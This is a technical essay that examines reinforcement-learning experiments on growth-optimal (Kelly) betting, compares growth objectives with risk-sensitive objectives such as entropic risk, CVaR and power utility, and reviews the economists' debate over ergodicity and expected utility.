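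They also trained individual agents on the whole range of p, with a new value in each episode. This was less stable and needed more episodes and longer games, but the stakes again approached the Kelly stake as M increased. The paper describes the policy with few repetitions as an expected-value strategy that underestimates the optimal bet, but an expected-value strategy would bet too much at most values of p. If these agents bet too little, they had not learned to maximize expected wealth either, and part of the improvement at higher M may reflect more effective learning.

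Baumann and colleagues also tested a similar actor-critic agent on the original coin toss. They first applied its learned stake repeatedly, regardless of current wealth. They then let the agent choose again in each round based on its current wealth, rescaled to suit the network. It did better than the standard agent in both cases.

### Repetition leaves the best policy unchanged

These results are puzzling because the reward still measures wealth. In the investment test, it is final wealth minus initial wealth. The rounds are independent, so expected final wealth is

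10 × (1 + f(2.8p − 0.8))^M.

For any p above 0.286, expected wealth is highest at a full stake, whatever the value of M. Repeating the bet widens the gap in expected wealth between a full stake and a smaller one, as the table shows for p = 0.5.

| Rounds M | Mean, full stake | Mean, Kelly stake | Median, full stake | Median, Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 76 | 0.78 | 28 |
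| 20 | 120,900 | 579 | 0.06 | 76 |

The same holds for the choice between two actions. Expected wealth after M risky rounds is (2 − 1.5p)^M, which exceeds 1.2^M whenever p is below 0.533. The DQN's discount factor of 0.9 does not change this threshold. An agent that perfectly maximized its reward would therefore behave the same way with M = 20 as with M = 1. If the programs match their published descriptions, the agents that moved towards the growth policy must have failed to maximize their stated objective.

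### Typical outcomes and rare wins

Verbruggen and colleagues attribute the change to typical outcomes dominating an agent's experience once the choice repeats often enough. Baumann and colleagues add that very large gains become exceptionally rare as episodes get longer, so the average an agent observes moves closer to the most likely result. Part of this is well established, since nearly every long run approaches the time-average growth rate.

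However, typical outcomes are only more common, and an average of final wealth also depends on how large each outcome is. Rare wins drop out of that average only if the training data contains too few of them, which can happen when episodes are long. With p = 0.5, a full stake and 40 rounds, about 90% of expected wealth comes from runs with at least 36 wins, and only one run in 11 million has that many. An agent would almost certainly see no such run in 100,000 episodes.

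The published tests of the investment problem used at most 20 rounds, which is too few to make the episodes that produce most of the expected wealth too rare to appear in training. With 20 rounds and a full stake, 87% of expected wealth comes from episodes with at least 18 wins. These occur about once in 5,000 episodes, so 100,000 episodes would include about 20 of them. An agent already at the Kelly stake gets evidence for betting more much sooner, because about two thirds of its expected wealth comes from episodes with at least 14 wins, which occur once in 17. With five rounds, even winning every round occurs once in 32 episodes.

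We can also calculate which stake would have earned the most in the data. For a single run with k wins in M rounds, it is 1.75k/M − 0.5, or a full stake if this exceeds one. The luckiest of 100,000 runs of 20 rounds usually has 19 wins, and the few luckiest runs contribute most of the average final wealth, so a full stake would still give the highest average. With 40 rounds, the best stake would be about 0.9, still far from the Kelly stake of 0.375. Missing wins therefore move the agent toward the Kelly stake, but not nearly far enough to explain a close match.

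The rarity of long winning runs should matter even less to a DQN, because it updates its estimates one step at a time. It can learn that ten doublings in a row are worth 1,024 without seeing such a run, by combining its estimates for single doublings. This fits the earlier finding that table-based agents with a separate state for each round needed Monte Carlo updates, but it makes the quick change in the DQN experiment harder to explain.

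### The loss function and the optimizer

Another possible explanation is the DQN's *loss function*, the formula that measures its prediction errors. The DQN uses Smooth L1, which squares errors below one but treats larger errors linearly, so a very large error changes an estimate no more than an error of one does. A network trained this way can therefore underestimate the value of rare, very large wins.

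With a starting wealth of 1 and a single bet, Smooth L1 makes no difference near the expected-value indifference point. The average risky outcome there is 1.2, so the errors after a win and a loss are 0.8 and 0.7. Because both are below one, the network learns the true mean. At higher wealth, the errors exceed one, and the estimate moves from the mean towards the more likely outcome. When p is below 0.5, that outcome is a doubling, so if the network fits its targets accurately, Smooth L1 can move the indifference point from 0.533 to about 0.5, but not to 0.368.

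In the investment test, the pseudocode trains the critic with squared error, but the table of settings lists Smooth L1 loss. The difference probably matters little, because the critic only provides a baseline. Subtracting a baseline changes how noisy the actor's updates are, but not their average direction before the optimizer rescales them.

Both experiments use Adam, an *optimizer* that turns errors into changes to the network's weights. Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent ones. With its usual memory settings, one isolated win can move a weight by at most about 32 times the learning rate in total, however large the win. This mainly limits the influence of events that occur less than once in about a thousand updates. It would weaken the effect of the largest wins at a full stake with M = 20, but not the effect of the runs with 14 or more wins that should make an agent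 at the Kelly stake bet more.

The DQN's learning rate may matter more. It is 0.8, compared with 0.001 in the investment test, and each update uses only two recorded steps. Such large updates can overwrite much of what the network has learned, so an agent's final preference may depend heavily on its last few outcomes. The average over 40 agents would then reflect how often the risky action did better instead of how much it earned.

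A simplified calculation shows what this could do. Suppose each agent compares one series of M risky rounds with M safe rounds and then prefers whichever ended with more wealth. Half the agents would prefer the safe action at the following values of p:

| Rounds M | Indifference point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.38 |

These values start near 0.533 and soon settle around 0.368, even though the expected-value indifference point does not change. A DQN doesn't compare whole series in this way, so the calculation shows only that such a mechanism is possible. It also doesn't explain the investment test, where the learning rate was much lower.

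Limited exploration could add to the effect. The DQN agents eventually choose at random only 5% of the time, so an agent that has come to prefer the safe action after some bad luck will try the risky one in only 2.5% of later choices. This gives it little chance to correct the mistake.

Another problem with the printed algorithm is that it still adds a discounted estimate of future wealth after the last bet of each episode. The safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2 per round and the discount factor is 0.9, so the discounted value grows by 8% with each further round. If the reward is the change in wealth, the estimates don't converge to a finite value unless the actual code omits this addition after the last bet.

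### How to tell the explanations apart

If imperfect training causes the change, better training should reverse it. A researcher could keep M at 5, where even the luckiest runs are common, and train with many more episodes, larger batches and a learning rate that falls to zero. Replacing Smooth L1 with squared error and Adam with a simpler optimizer would remove their limits on how much large wins affect training. The indifference point should then return to 0.533 and the investment agent to a full stake. If experiencing compounding is enough to produce the growth policy, as Verbruggen and colleagues argue, agents should keep that policy despite these changes.

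Verbruggen and colleagues varied M but did not test these changes separately. Their agents trained on the whole range of p needed both more episodes and longer games to approach the Kelly stake. The need for more episodes seems to contradict the prediction, but because the games also had to be longer, the result does not isolate the effect of more data.

The closest evidence from another algorithm comes from the coin toss, where a PPO agent was trained on plain changes in wealth. Its enormous wins during training imply that its episodes lasted many rounds, yet its wealth still typically shrank. Training on a repeated compounding bet is therefore not always enough to prevent this. The comparison is imperfect because the PPO agent could change its stake every round, while the investment agent had to keep one stake for the whole episode.

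Temporal training also requires the agent to face the same choice several times. This is easy to arrange for a bet, but in many environments an action changes which choices are available next. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the agent then has to learn how its states develop over time, which is difficult in complex environments.

Verbruggen and colleagues present the method as an alternative to approaches that need to know in advance how wealth develops. Log-returns need this knowledge, but the learned transformation and the modified geometric mean work from observed rewards, like the method itself. An advantage of log-returns is that the Kelly stake exactly maximizes their objective, so more data and a better optimizer should bring the agent closer to that stake.

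## How growth objectives compare with risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

*Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* also replaces the expected return with another objective, so that the agent avoids unpredictable or very bad outcomes whether or not rewards compound. The field is much older than the growth-based methods. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) traces one of its central equations to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. The two approaches overlap because the field's classic objective becomes the Kelly criterion when applied to log wealth with the right setting.

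### The main objectives

An agent with *exponential utility* judges a policy by the expected value of exp(βR), where R is the return and β is a number that the designer chooses. *Entropic risk* converts this back into the units of the return:

J_β = (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)].

A negative β makes the agent risk-averse and a positive β makes it risk-seeking. As β approaches zero, J_β approaches the expected return. For small β, J_β is approximately E[R] + (β/2) Var[R]. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) credits this expansion to Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002).

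A *mean-variance* objective uses the first two terms directly, subtracting a multiple c of the variance from the expected return. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction p of runs, such as the worst 5%.

The table applies each objective to one round of the coin toss, for a player who stakes their entire wealth of 100 and ends with 150 or 60. The last row gives the geometric mean, which measures growth.

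| Objective | Formula | Value of playing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | E[R] | 105 |
| Entropic risk, β = −0.01 | (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)] | 95.2 |
| Mean-variance, c = 0.005 | E[R] − c Var[R] | 94.9 |
| CVaR, worst half | average of the worst 50% | 60 |
| Growth | exp(E[ln R]) | 94.9 |

A player who abstains keeps 100, so only the expected return favours playing. Entropic risk and growth almost agree here because β = −1/R, where R is the player's wealth. At any R, exponential utility with this β penalizes small fluctuations about as much as the logarithm does. As wealth grows, however, a player with log utility tolerates larger fluctuations, while a player with exponential utility does not because β stays fixed.

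Entropic risk also has a second interpretation, as a guard against a wrong model of the environment. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, use a known result that for negative β,

J_β = min over Q of {E_Q[R] + KL(Q, P)/|β|}.

P is the assumed distribution of outcomes, Q is any alternative, and the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* KL(Q, P) measures how far Q departs from P. The agent therefore prepares for an unfavourable distribution that is not too different from the one it expects. In the coin-toss example, the worst alternative is a coin that lands heads 29% of the time. Expected wealth is then 86, and the penalty for departing from a fair coin adds 9.2, which gives the 95.2 in the table.

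### When exponential utility matches long-run growth

Baumann and colleagues asked for which reward processes the exponential function would be an ergodicity transformation. They use h(R) = β exp(βR), which increases with R for either sign of β. Its slope is β² exp(βR). Since the slope of an ergodicity transformation must be inversely proportional to the noise, the noise in the return has to be

b(R) = s/(β² exp(βR)).

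For positive β, the fluctuations must therefore shrink exponentially as the return rises. The changes in h must also have a constant average m, so a run that starts with a return of zero has h = β + mt + sW(t) at time t, where W(t) is the accumulated random noise. Solving for the return gives

R(t) = (1/β) ln[(β + mt + sW(t))/β].

With positive β and m, the return in a long run is roughly (1/β) ln(mt/β), so the steps from 100 to 1,000 add only as much as the steps from 10 to 100. Baumann and colleagues conclude that the exponential transformation suits logarithmic returns but is the wrong choice for the coin toss, where wealth changes exponentially.

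This conclusion needs a restriction in the risk-averse case, where β is negative and h is below zero for every finite return. If h rises on average, it will reach zero in a finite time, and the return will then be infinite. With β = −1 and an average rise of 0.01 per step, this takes 100 steps on average. The published formula still produces numbers after this point because it has absolute value bars inside the logarithm, but they describe a return coming back down from infinity. A risk-averse exponential therefore can't be the ergodicity transformation of a return that stays finite and keeps growing. More generally, a transformation with an upper limit can't rise at a positive average rate forever.

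The exponential transformation can match a return that falls logarithmically, at least until an unusually lucky run pushes h up to zero. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose reward is the negative of its distance from a target. If the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the total reward falls like −ln t, quickly at first and then more slowly. The transformation then gives every step about the same weight.

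They also cite research on logarithmic *regret* as evidence that logarithmic returns are common, but logarithmic regret does not imply a logarithmic return. Regret is the total reward an agent misses by not following the best policy from the start. If an agent could earn 5 points per step and its regret grows logarithmically, its return still grows by almost 5 points per step.

### The coin-toss test

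Baumann and colleagues also trained agents on the coin toss with the exponential transformation, for several values of β that they do not list. With negative β, the agents consistently learned to stake nothing, so they did far worse than the agents trained on log-returns or the learned transformation. With positive β, the numbers soon became too large for the computer.

Both results depend on the scale of β. For a risk-averse agent that looks one round ahead and stakes an amount x, the expected utility is highest when

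0.5 exp(−0.5|β|x) = 0.4 exp(0.4|β|x),

which gives x = ln(1.25)/(0.9|β|) ≈ 0.25/|β|. Wealth does not appear in this formula. The agent stakes the same amount whether it has 100 or 10,000, unless it has less than that amount.

| β | Best amount to stake | Share of a wealth of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 248 | everything (limited by wealth) |
| −0.01 | 24.8 | 25% |
| −0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.25% |

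For any negative β, the optimal stake on a favourable bet is above zero, because a small enough stake always adds more expected gain than risk. At β = −1, however, the optimal stake would be too small to distinguish from zero in a plot. At β = −0.01, the first bet would almost equal the Kelly stake.

Learning may also have failed for numerical reasons. At β = −1 and a wealth of 100, the transformed return is about −4 × 10^−44, so the agent receives almost no signal to learn from. Granados and Pacheco show this problem on cart-pole, where they trained networks to predict exponentiated returns at β = −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. With negative β, the predictions and updates were close to zero, and with positive β they were orders of magnitude larger than those of a standard DQN. Only one of the four settings led to an optimal policy, although the preferred policy should be the same in all four, because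 cart-pole is deterministic once the episode has started and entropic risk therefore equals the ordinary return for every β. When they instead had the network output the logarithm of the exponentiated value and limited the size of the updates, all four settings worked.

This method could also prevent the overflow with positive β. At β = 1, only five heads in a row with a full stake raise wealth to 759, and exp(759) exceeds the largest double-precision number. Better numerical methods would still not make the agent cautious. With positive β, the favourable odds and the spread of outcomes both increase the agent's objective, so its best policy is to stake everything.

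Exponential utility is still a poor match for the coin toss, even with a well-chosen β. If the player could go into debt, staking 24.8 every round would be optimal at β = −0.01 for a game of any length. Wealth would then rise by 1.24 a round on average and reach about 1,340 after 1,000 rounds, compared with a median of 49,800 for the Kelly stake. The two stakes are similar at first, but the one under exponential utility does not increase as wealth grows. This explains why no fixed β would maximize growth, whereas the experiment by Baumann and colleagues shows only that the exponential transformation did not work at the settings they tried.

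### From expected wealth to Kelly with one parameter

A designer can correct this by applying entropic risk to the logarithm of wealth. Since exp(β ln R) = R^β, the objective becomes

(1/β) ln E[R(T)^β].

Applying entropic risk to log-returns ranks policies the same way as *power utility*, which economists write as R^β/β. At β = 1, the agent maximizes expected wealth. As β approaches zero, the objective approaches E[ln R(T)], and the agent chooses the Kelly stake. Negative values of β make the agent more cautious than Kelly. The designer only has to give log-returns to an algorithm that already optimizes entropic risk.

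In the coin toss, the best stake is the same fraction of wealth in every round:

F = (k − 1)/(0.5 + 0.4k), where k = 1.25^(1/(1−β)),

with an upper limit of one. The table shows the results of 1,000 rounds with a starting wealth of 100.

| β | Best stake F | Growth per round | Median wealth | Wealth reached in 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected wealth) | 1.00 | −5.1% | 1.3 × 10^−21 | 6 × 10^−32 |
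| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 100 | 0.0009 |
| 0 (Kelly) | 0.25 | +0.62% | 49,800 | 150 |
| −1 | 0.125 | +0.47% | 10,500 | 580 |
| −4 | 0.05 | +0.22% | 930 | 290 |

An agent with β = 0.5 is risk-averse about wealth by the usual definition, since it prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same mean. Yet its wealth does not grow in the long run, so risk aversion alone is not enough to prevent poor growth. Above β ≈ 0.76, the agent bets all its wealth.

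At β = −1, the agent's growth rate is a quarter lower than with the Kelly stake, but the level that 95% of runs reach is almost four times as high. This level is lower at β = −4 than at β = −1, because the agent bets so little that both lucky and unlucky runs grow slowly.

Reading β as a guard against a wrong model gives it a practical meaning here. With β = −1, the agent bets exactly like a Kelly player who believes the coin has a 47.2% chance of landing heads. With β = −4, the believed chance is 45.5%. It never falls below 44.4%, the point at which the game stops being favourable. A designer who is unsure of the odds can therefore choose β by asking how much worse the odds could plausibly be.

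### Who sets the degree of caution

With the growth objective, the reward process, not the designer, determines how cautious the agent should be. For geometric Brownian motion, the growth rate μ − σ²/2 is a mean-variance objective for percentage gains, with a fixed weight of one half on the variance. Applying the same weight to the coin toss gives a score of 0.05F − ½ × 0.2025F², which is highest at F ≈ 0.247, close to the exact Kelly stake. The growth and mean-variance objectives nearly agree here because the percentage gains are small. Baumann and colleagues leave variance-based objectives to future work.

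A growth objective has no risk setting to choose, which is an advantage when the designer wants the fastest long-run growth. But it can't accommodate an owner who would accept slower growth if it were steadier. Such an owner could use power utility with negative β or bet a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount.

Exponential and mean-variance objectives have a risk parameter, β, whose appropriate value depends on the unit of wealth. A β of −0.01 for wealth in dollars corresponds to −0.0001 for the same wealth in cents. Copying β from one task to another may therefore produce an agent that bets everything or almost nothing. The β in power utility doesn't have this problem, because changing the unit of wealth only adds a constant to the objective.

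CVaR has no unit either, but the stake that maximizes it depends on the length of the game. Over a single round of the coin toss, the average result in the worst share p of cases is proportional to the stake, so it is best to stake nothing if p is below 90% and everything if p is above. Over 1,000 rounds, the constant stake that maximizes CVaR for the worst 5% of runs is about 0.11. Over 10,000 rounds it is about 0.21, because even unlucky runs then have close to half heads. The stake approaches the Kelly stake as the game gets longer, while power utility with a fixed β gives the same stake for any length.

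### Whether dynamic programming still works

The Bellman recursion, or dynamic programming, finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step. It requires that the agent can choose its next action without knowing how much it has already earned or what would have happened in other states. Marthe and colleagues prove that, among objectives that change continuously with the distribution of returns, dynamic programming can exactly optimize only expected return, exponential utility and objectives essentially equivalent to them. Their proof assumes a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

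Exponential utility qualifies because exp(β × total reward) is the product of one factor for past rewards and another for future ones. The past factor is the same for every available action, so the agent can ignore it. If the reward for an action is known, the recursion is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/β) ln E[exp(β max Q(s′, a′))],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ in the next state s′.

Applying CVaR, the average return over a worst fraction of runs, at each step can lead to a different choice from maximizing it over the whole run. Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of receiving 1,000 points immediately. Otherwise, it must choose between a certain 40 points and a coin flip that gives 100 or nothing. The designer wants to maximize the average over the worst half of runs. Before the start, that half consists of exactly the runs in which the robot has to make this choice, so the coin flip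 is the better plan because it averages 50 points. But a recursion that applies CVaR again when the robot reaches the choice would pick the certain 40, because the worst half of the coin flip's outcomes gives nothing.

Designers can optimize CVaR and other objectives by adding the total reward so far to the agent's state, as Bäuerle proposed with Ott in 2011 and with Rieder in 2014. Marthe and colleagues note that the algorithms then need much more computation. They also show that *distributional reinforcement learning*, in which the agent learns the whole distribution of returns instead of the mean, does not let dynamic programming optimize any additional objectives exactly.

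Log-returns are compatible with this theorem because the agent still maximizes an ordinary expected sum, and in the coin toss it does not need to observe its wealth. With other ergodicity transformations, the new reward h(R(t+1)) − h(R(t)) usually depends on the current return. When it does, the agent's state must include the return, as in the method of Bäuerle and Rieder.

Discounting causes a further problem for exponential utility. Later rewards are smaller after discounting, so an agent with a fixed β becomes less and less cautious about them, and its best action in a given state can change over time. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, avoid this by using a recursion that Porteus proposed in 1975, which keeps the degree of caution constant:

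Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (γ/θ) ln E[exp(−θ max Q(s′, a′))].

Here θ is a positive number that measures risk aversion. They present the first algorithms similar to Q-learning for this discounted problem and prove that the algorithms converge.

The solution does not generally give the expected exponential utility of the discounted return, although Thoppe and colleagues also state that it does. Their recursion averages over later outcomes and then raises the average to the power γ, whereas the expected utility of the discounted return requires taking the γ-th powers before averaging. Noorani and colleagues include this difference as an error term, which disappears only when γ = 1. The algorithms still find the best policy for the Porteus recursion, which is a reasonable objective.

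### Ruin and other worst outcomes

Thoppe and colleagues illustrate risk aversion with an agent that can either wait, for no reward, or take an action that earns 1 point but has a 1% chance of trapping it permanently in a state where it loses 10 points per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that maximizes expected return takes the risky action, which has a value of 0.92. With θ = 0.1, that value falls to −47.6, so the agent waits.

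A longer horizon would have the same effect, as it did for the delivery robot. Taking the risk at every step has a positive expected discounted return only if γ is below 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909, so at γ = 0.91 an ordinary agent would also wait. The example therefore shows how risk aversion can make up for heavy discounting.

The objectives differ more when an agent can lose all its wealth. A growth-maximizing agent refuses any bet that could leave it with nothing, because the log-return would be minus infinity. An agent with power utility and negative β also refuses. With exponential utility, losing everything has a finite utility, so an agent with a wealth of 100 and β = −0.01 would accept up to a 37% chance of total loss if the prize were large enough. At β = −0.1, it would accept at most a 0.005% chance.

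CVaR does not distinguish between policies once ruin is common enough to fill the worst share of runs, which is the share it averages. If wealth cannot fall below zero and CVaR averages the worst 5% of runs, a policy that ends in ruin 6% of the time scores zero, and so does one that ends in ruin 60% of the time. The growth objective also scores these two policies equally, but exponential utility does not, which makes it more useful when some risk of ruin is unavoidable.

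### How much data the agent needs

The growth objective, E[ln R], has the logarithm inside the expected value, so each observed log-return is an unbiased estimate of the objective. Entropic risk, ln E[exp(βR)], has the logarithm outside, and taking the logarithm of a single sample gives a biased estimate. Thoppe and colleagues propose two algorithms to address this. One keeps a running average of the exponential, which it updates faster than the Q-values, and takes the logarithm of that average. The other learns the exponential values directly and converts them at the end.

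Averages of exponentials also depend heavily on rare outcomes. With power utility at β = −1 in the coin toss, the agent has to estimate the average of 1/R after 1,000 rounds. At the best stake of 0.125, it needs about 2,100 complete runs for a standard error of 10%, or 0.1 in the logarithm of that average. Estimating average log wealth with an error of 0.1 takes about 310 runs. More caution widens the gap because very unlucky runs then have more influence. An algorithm that learns from single rounds can avoid much of this extra sampling because it does not have to wait for a whole unlucky run.

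CVaR has a more obvious drawback because it counts only the worst runs. With p = 5%, an agent that learns from complete episodes gets information about its objective from one episode in twenty. Distributional methods also use the other episodes, but they have to approximate the distribution of returns. Marthe and colleagues prove that when such a method represents the distribution by N values, the error in the estimated CVaR is at most H²Δ/(2Np), where H is the number of steps and Δ is the range of a single reward. They tested this on a chain of 70 steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. For p = 10% and N = 1,000, the bound is 24.5, more than a third of the maximum return of 70. The actual errors were smaller but also grew with the square of the number of steps. For exponential utility, the corresponding bound grows exponentially with the range of the return.

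In *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026) give what they believe is the first guarantee for learning exponential utility from a single endless run without a model of the environment. The number of samples needed grows as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. This is the usual rate for estimating an average, although the constants depend on the problem and can be large. The guarantee requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and a Markov chain that is ergodic under every policy.

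Log-returns in the coin toss, unlike wealth, meet these conditions if the agent chooses from a finite list of stakes, because the game then has a single state and bounded rewards. Applying the algorithm of Mirza and colleagues to log-returns would therefore maximize power utility for negative β, with a known rate of convergence. None of the growth-based methods that learn their own transformation has a comparable guarantee for compounding wealth.

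## Whether the growth rate is the right thing to maximize

Economists have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether long-run growth is the right thing to maximize, and their arguments also apply to learning agents.

### The argument from a single life

In his 2019 *Nature Physics* article, Peters argued that a person lives through one sequence of outcomes and never receives the average over all possible sequences. He concluded that what people should maximize depends on how their wealth changes over time. They should maximize the expected change in wealth if gains are additive, and the expected change in its logarithm if gains compound. He suggested that people who seem to differ in their taste for risk may differ only in their circumstances.

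*Expected utility theory*, the standard account in economics, instead assumes that each person has a utility function reflecting their tastes and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Two people can therefore reasonably stake different amounts on the same bet. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters acknowledged that maximizing growth is mathematically equivalent to maximizing Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. But he objected to letting people choose any utility function, because they could use that freedom to justify reckless behaviour.

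For reinforcement learning, Baumann and colleagues make the more cautious claim that the expected value is a poor objective *if* we care how an individual agent performs after training, as they think we usually do in medicine, finance and robotics. But a designer who cares only about a single run may still not want to maximize its growth.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson agreed that the growth maximizer almost always wins in the end. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he wrote that such a player will beat him "with odds that go to one" as the number of plays rises. But in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he had rejected the inference that maximizing growth over a long sequence must therefore also maximize, at least approximately, the expected utility of final wealth.

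After two rounds of the coin toss with the Kelly stake of 0.25, a player who starts with 100 has 126.56, 101.25, 101.25 or 81. With a stake of 0.5, the player has 156.25, 100, 100 or 64. The Kelly player is ahead in three of the four sequences.

Three hypothetical players value final wealth W as √W, ln W and −1/W. The table shows the guaranteed sum that each would consider as good as playing the two rounds.

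| Stake in each round | Player with √W | Player with ln W | Player with −1/W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 101.10 | 100.94 | 100.62 |
| 0.25 | 101.88 | 101.25 | 100.00 |
| 0.50 | 102.52 | 100.00 | 95.18 |

Each player prefers a different stake. The cautious third player sees no advantage in the Kelly stake over keeping the original 100.

Playing more rounds doesn't bring the players' preferences closer together. After 1,000 rounds on the same tosses, a Kelly player is ahead of a player who stakes half in about 96% of runs. But the player with utility √W would value the half stake at about 25 million and the Kelly stake at about 1.1 million. About half of the expected utility from the half stake comes from runs with at least 556 heads, which occur about once in 4,500 runs.

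*Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods* (Merton and Samuelson, 1972) also addresses this mistake. The law of large numbers applies to the growth rate, but utility depends on wealth. After 1,000 rounds at the Kelly stake, the growth rate has a standard deviation of only 0.0035 per round, yet wealth one standard deviation above the median is 34 times the median.

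Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts these points but says supporters of the Kelly strategy never claimed otherwise. He illustrates the risk with a simulation of 700 favourable bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the amount staked. Out of 1,000 Kelly players who started with 1,000 dollars, 870 made a profit and 166 multiplied their money by more than 100, but the unluckiest ended with 18 dollars. When the players staked half as much, 954 made a profit and the lowest result was 145 dollars, but median wealth fell by more than half.

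Ziemba also cites Markowitz, who considers it fair to say that the growth maximizer does better in the long run because it eventually takes a permanent lead. But Markowitz adds that this does not settle what an investor with a finite life and spending needs should do.

Samuelson's objection shows that growth is one goal among several. In his letters to Ziemba, he seemed to favour the utility function −1/W as a description of real investors, and in the coin toss this function leads to half the Kelly stake. His objection doesn't make that stake sensible for anyone with a different utility function.

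The growth rate is also a flawed goal because it ignores any loss that happens only once. A player who throws away 99% of their wealth and then bets the Kelly stake has the same long-run growth rate as a Kelly bettor who starts with all their wealth, although the first player needs about 740 rounds to recover the loss. Agents trained on log-returns over a finite episode don't have this problem, because their objective, expected log wealth, counts the loss.

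### Whether expected utility theory needs ergodicity

Peters also claimed that expected utility theory implicitly assumes ergodicity. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, reply that the theory assumes nothing about processes over time. It covers a single decision by one person and weighs outcomes by their probabilities, though only one outcome will happen. Its best-known justifications, by Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage, derive it from rules for consistent choice without referring to averages over people or time.

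Expected utility theory can also handle repeated bets. Ford, an economist who has criticized Peters's approach, points out that any finite series of multiplicative bets is equivalent to a single gamble if only the final result matters. For example, two full-stake rounds of the coin toss are one gamble with a 25% chance of 225, a 50% chance of 90 and a 25% chance of 36. Someone with logarithmic utility would refuse this gamble, and explaining why doesn't require a separate theory of time.

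Doctor and colleagues then offer a case in which the growth rate seems to give the wrong answer. A person with 10,000 dollars must go through three rounds of one of two processes:

- Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent.
- Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with probability 99.99%, and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000.

Process B leaves the person with 10 million dollars in more than 99.9% of cases. Yet it has a lower growth rate than Process A, because its tiny chance of disaster subtracts 20 from the average base-ten logarithm in each round, while Process A subtracts only three.

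The example is extreme, but it shows how long a "long run" may have to be. It takes about 6,900 rounds for disaster to strike half the players of process B, and the growth rate is irrelevant to a three-round decision. A designer should therefore compare the length of the agent's task with how long the rare events that affect the growth rate take to occur.

### Spending and investing

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches in a standard investment problem. An investor divides wealth between a safe asset that pays r and shares that follow geometric Brownian motion with average growth μ and volatility σ. The growth maximizer invests a fraction

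θ = (μ − r)/σ²

in shares. An expected-utility maximizer with constant relative risk aversion γ, which is one minus the β of power utility, invests (μ − r)/(γσ²). The two agree only if γ = 1, the case of logarithmic utility.

If shares are expected to earn 5 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 20%, the growth maximizer invests 125% of their wealth in shares and so has to borrow. An investor with γ = 2 invests 62.5%. One could test Peters's approach by checking whether investors hold the growth-maximizing proportion, so this problem, which Toda supplies, is a counterexample to his argument that the approach is not falsifiable.

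His other complaint is more useful for reinforcement learning. He describes someone who lives for three periods, earns an income, invests part of it and spends the rest. Maximizing the growth of savings would mean never spending anything, which defeats the purpose of saving. Doctor and colleagues similarly note that people want to spend more at some times of life, such as when raising children.

A farming robot faces the same choice if it can either replant its grain or deliver it to people to eat. If its reward is the growth of its grain store, it will never deliver any. The designer has to specify how much a delivery is worth and how to weigh later deliveries against earlier ones. If spending has logarithmic value and there is no outside income, the Kelly stake is still the best way to invest whatever remains, but the dynamics of the investment don't determine how quickly to spend.

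### Ford and Kay's criticism and the reply

In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe Peters's programme as traditional growth optimization with a new metaphysical justification. They argue that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty must include psychology, and that Peters and his collaborators misunderstand how utility theories work.

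Eleven researchers, seven of whom had also worked on the reinforcement learning methods, answered Ford and Kay in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023). They take Ford and Kay to claim that the growth approach applies only once uncertainty has practically disappeared. They reply that uncertainty is still large where their model operates, and that laboratory experiments have found behaviour for which the model and expected utility theory make different predictions. In their *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay say that the reply misreads their paper and doesn't answer their criticism.

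The coin toss supports Hulme and colleagues on the amount of uncertainty. At the Kelly stake, the growth rate over 1,000 rounds has a standard deviation more than half its mean, and final wealth varies far more. But this also brings back Samuelson's question. If results differ this much from run to run, a player needs a way to weigh good results against bad ones, and the logarithm is only one possible weighting.

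### What experiments on people can show

*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) describes one such experiment. Participants chose between gambles that changed their money by fixed amounts in one part and by percentages in the other. Their choices fitted roughly linear utility in the first part and roughly logarithmic utility in the second, as expected if they were maximizing growth over time. This is evidence against each person having one fixed utility function for every situation.

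Doctor and colleagues suggest another explanation. Participants started each part with about 150 dollars and made 312 choices, but only ten, picked at random, counted towards the final payment. Meder and colleagues analysed each choice as if the participants received its result immediately. Doctor and colleagues also point out that compounding gambles are harder to assess, which could make people more cautious without any change in their utility function.

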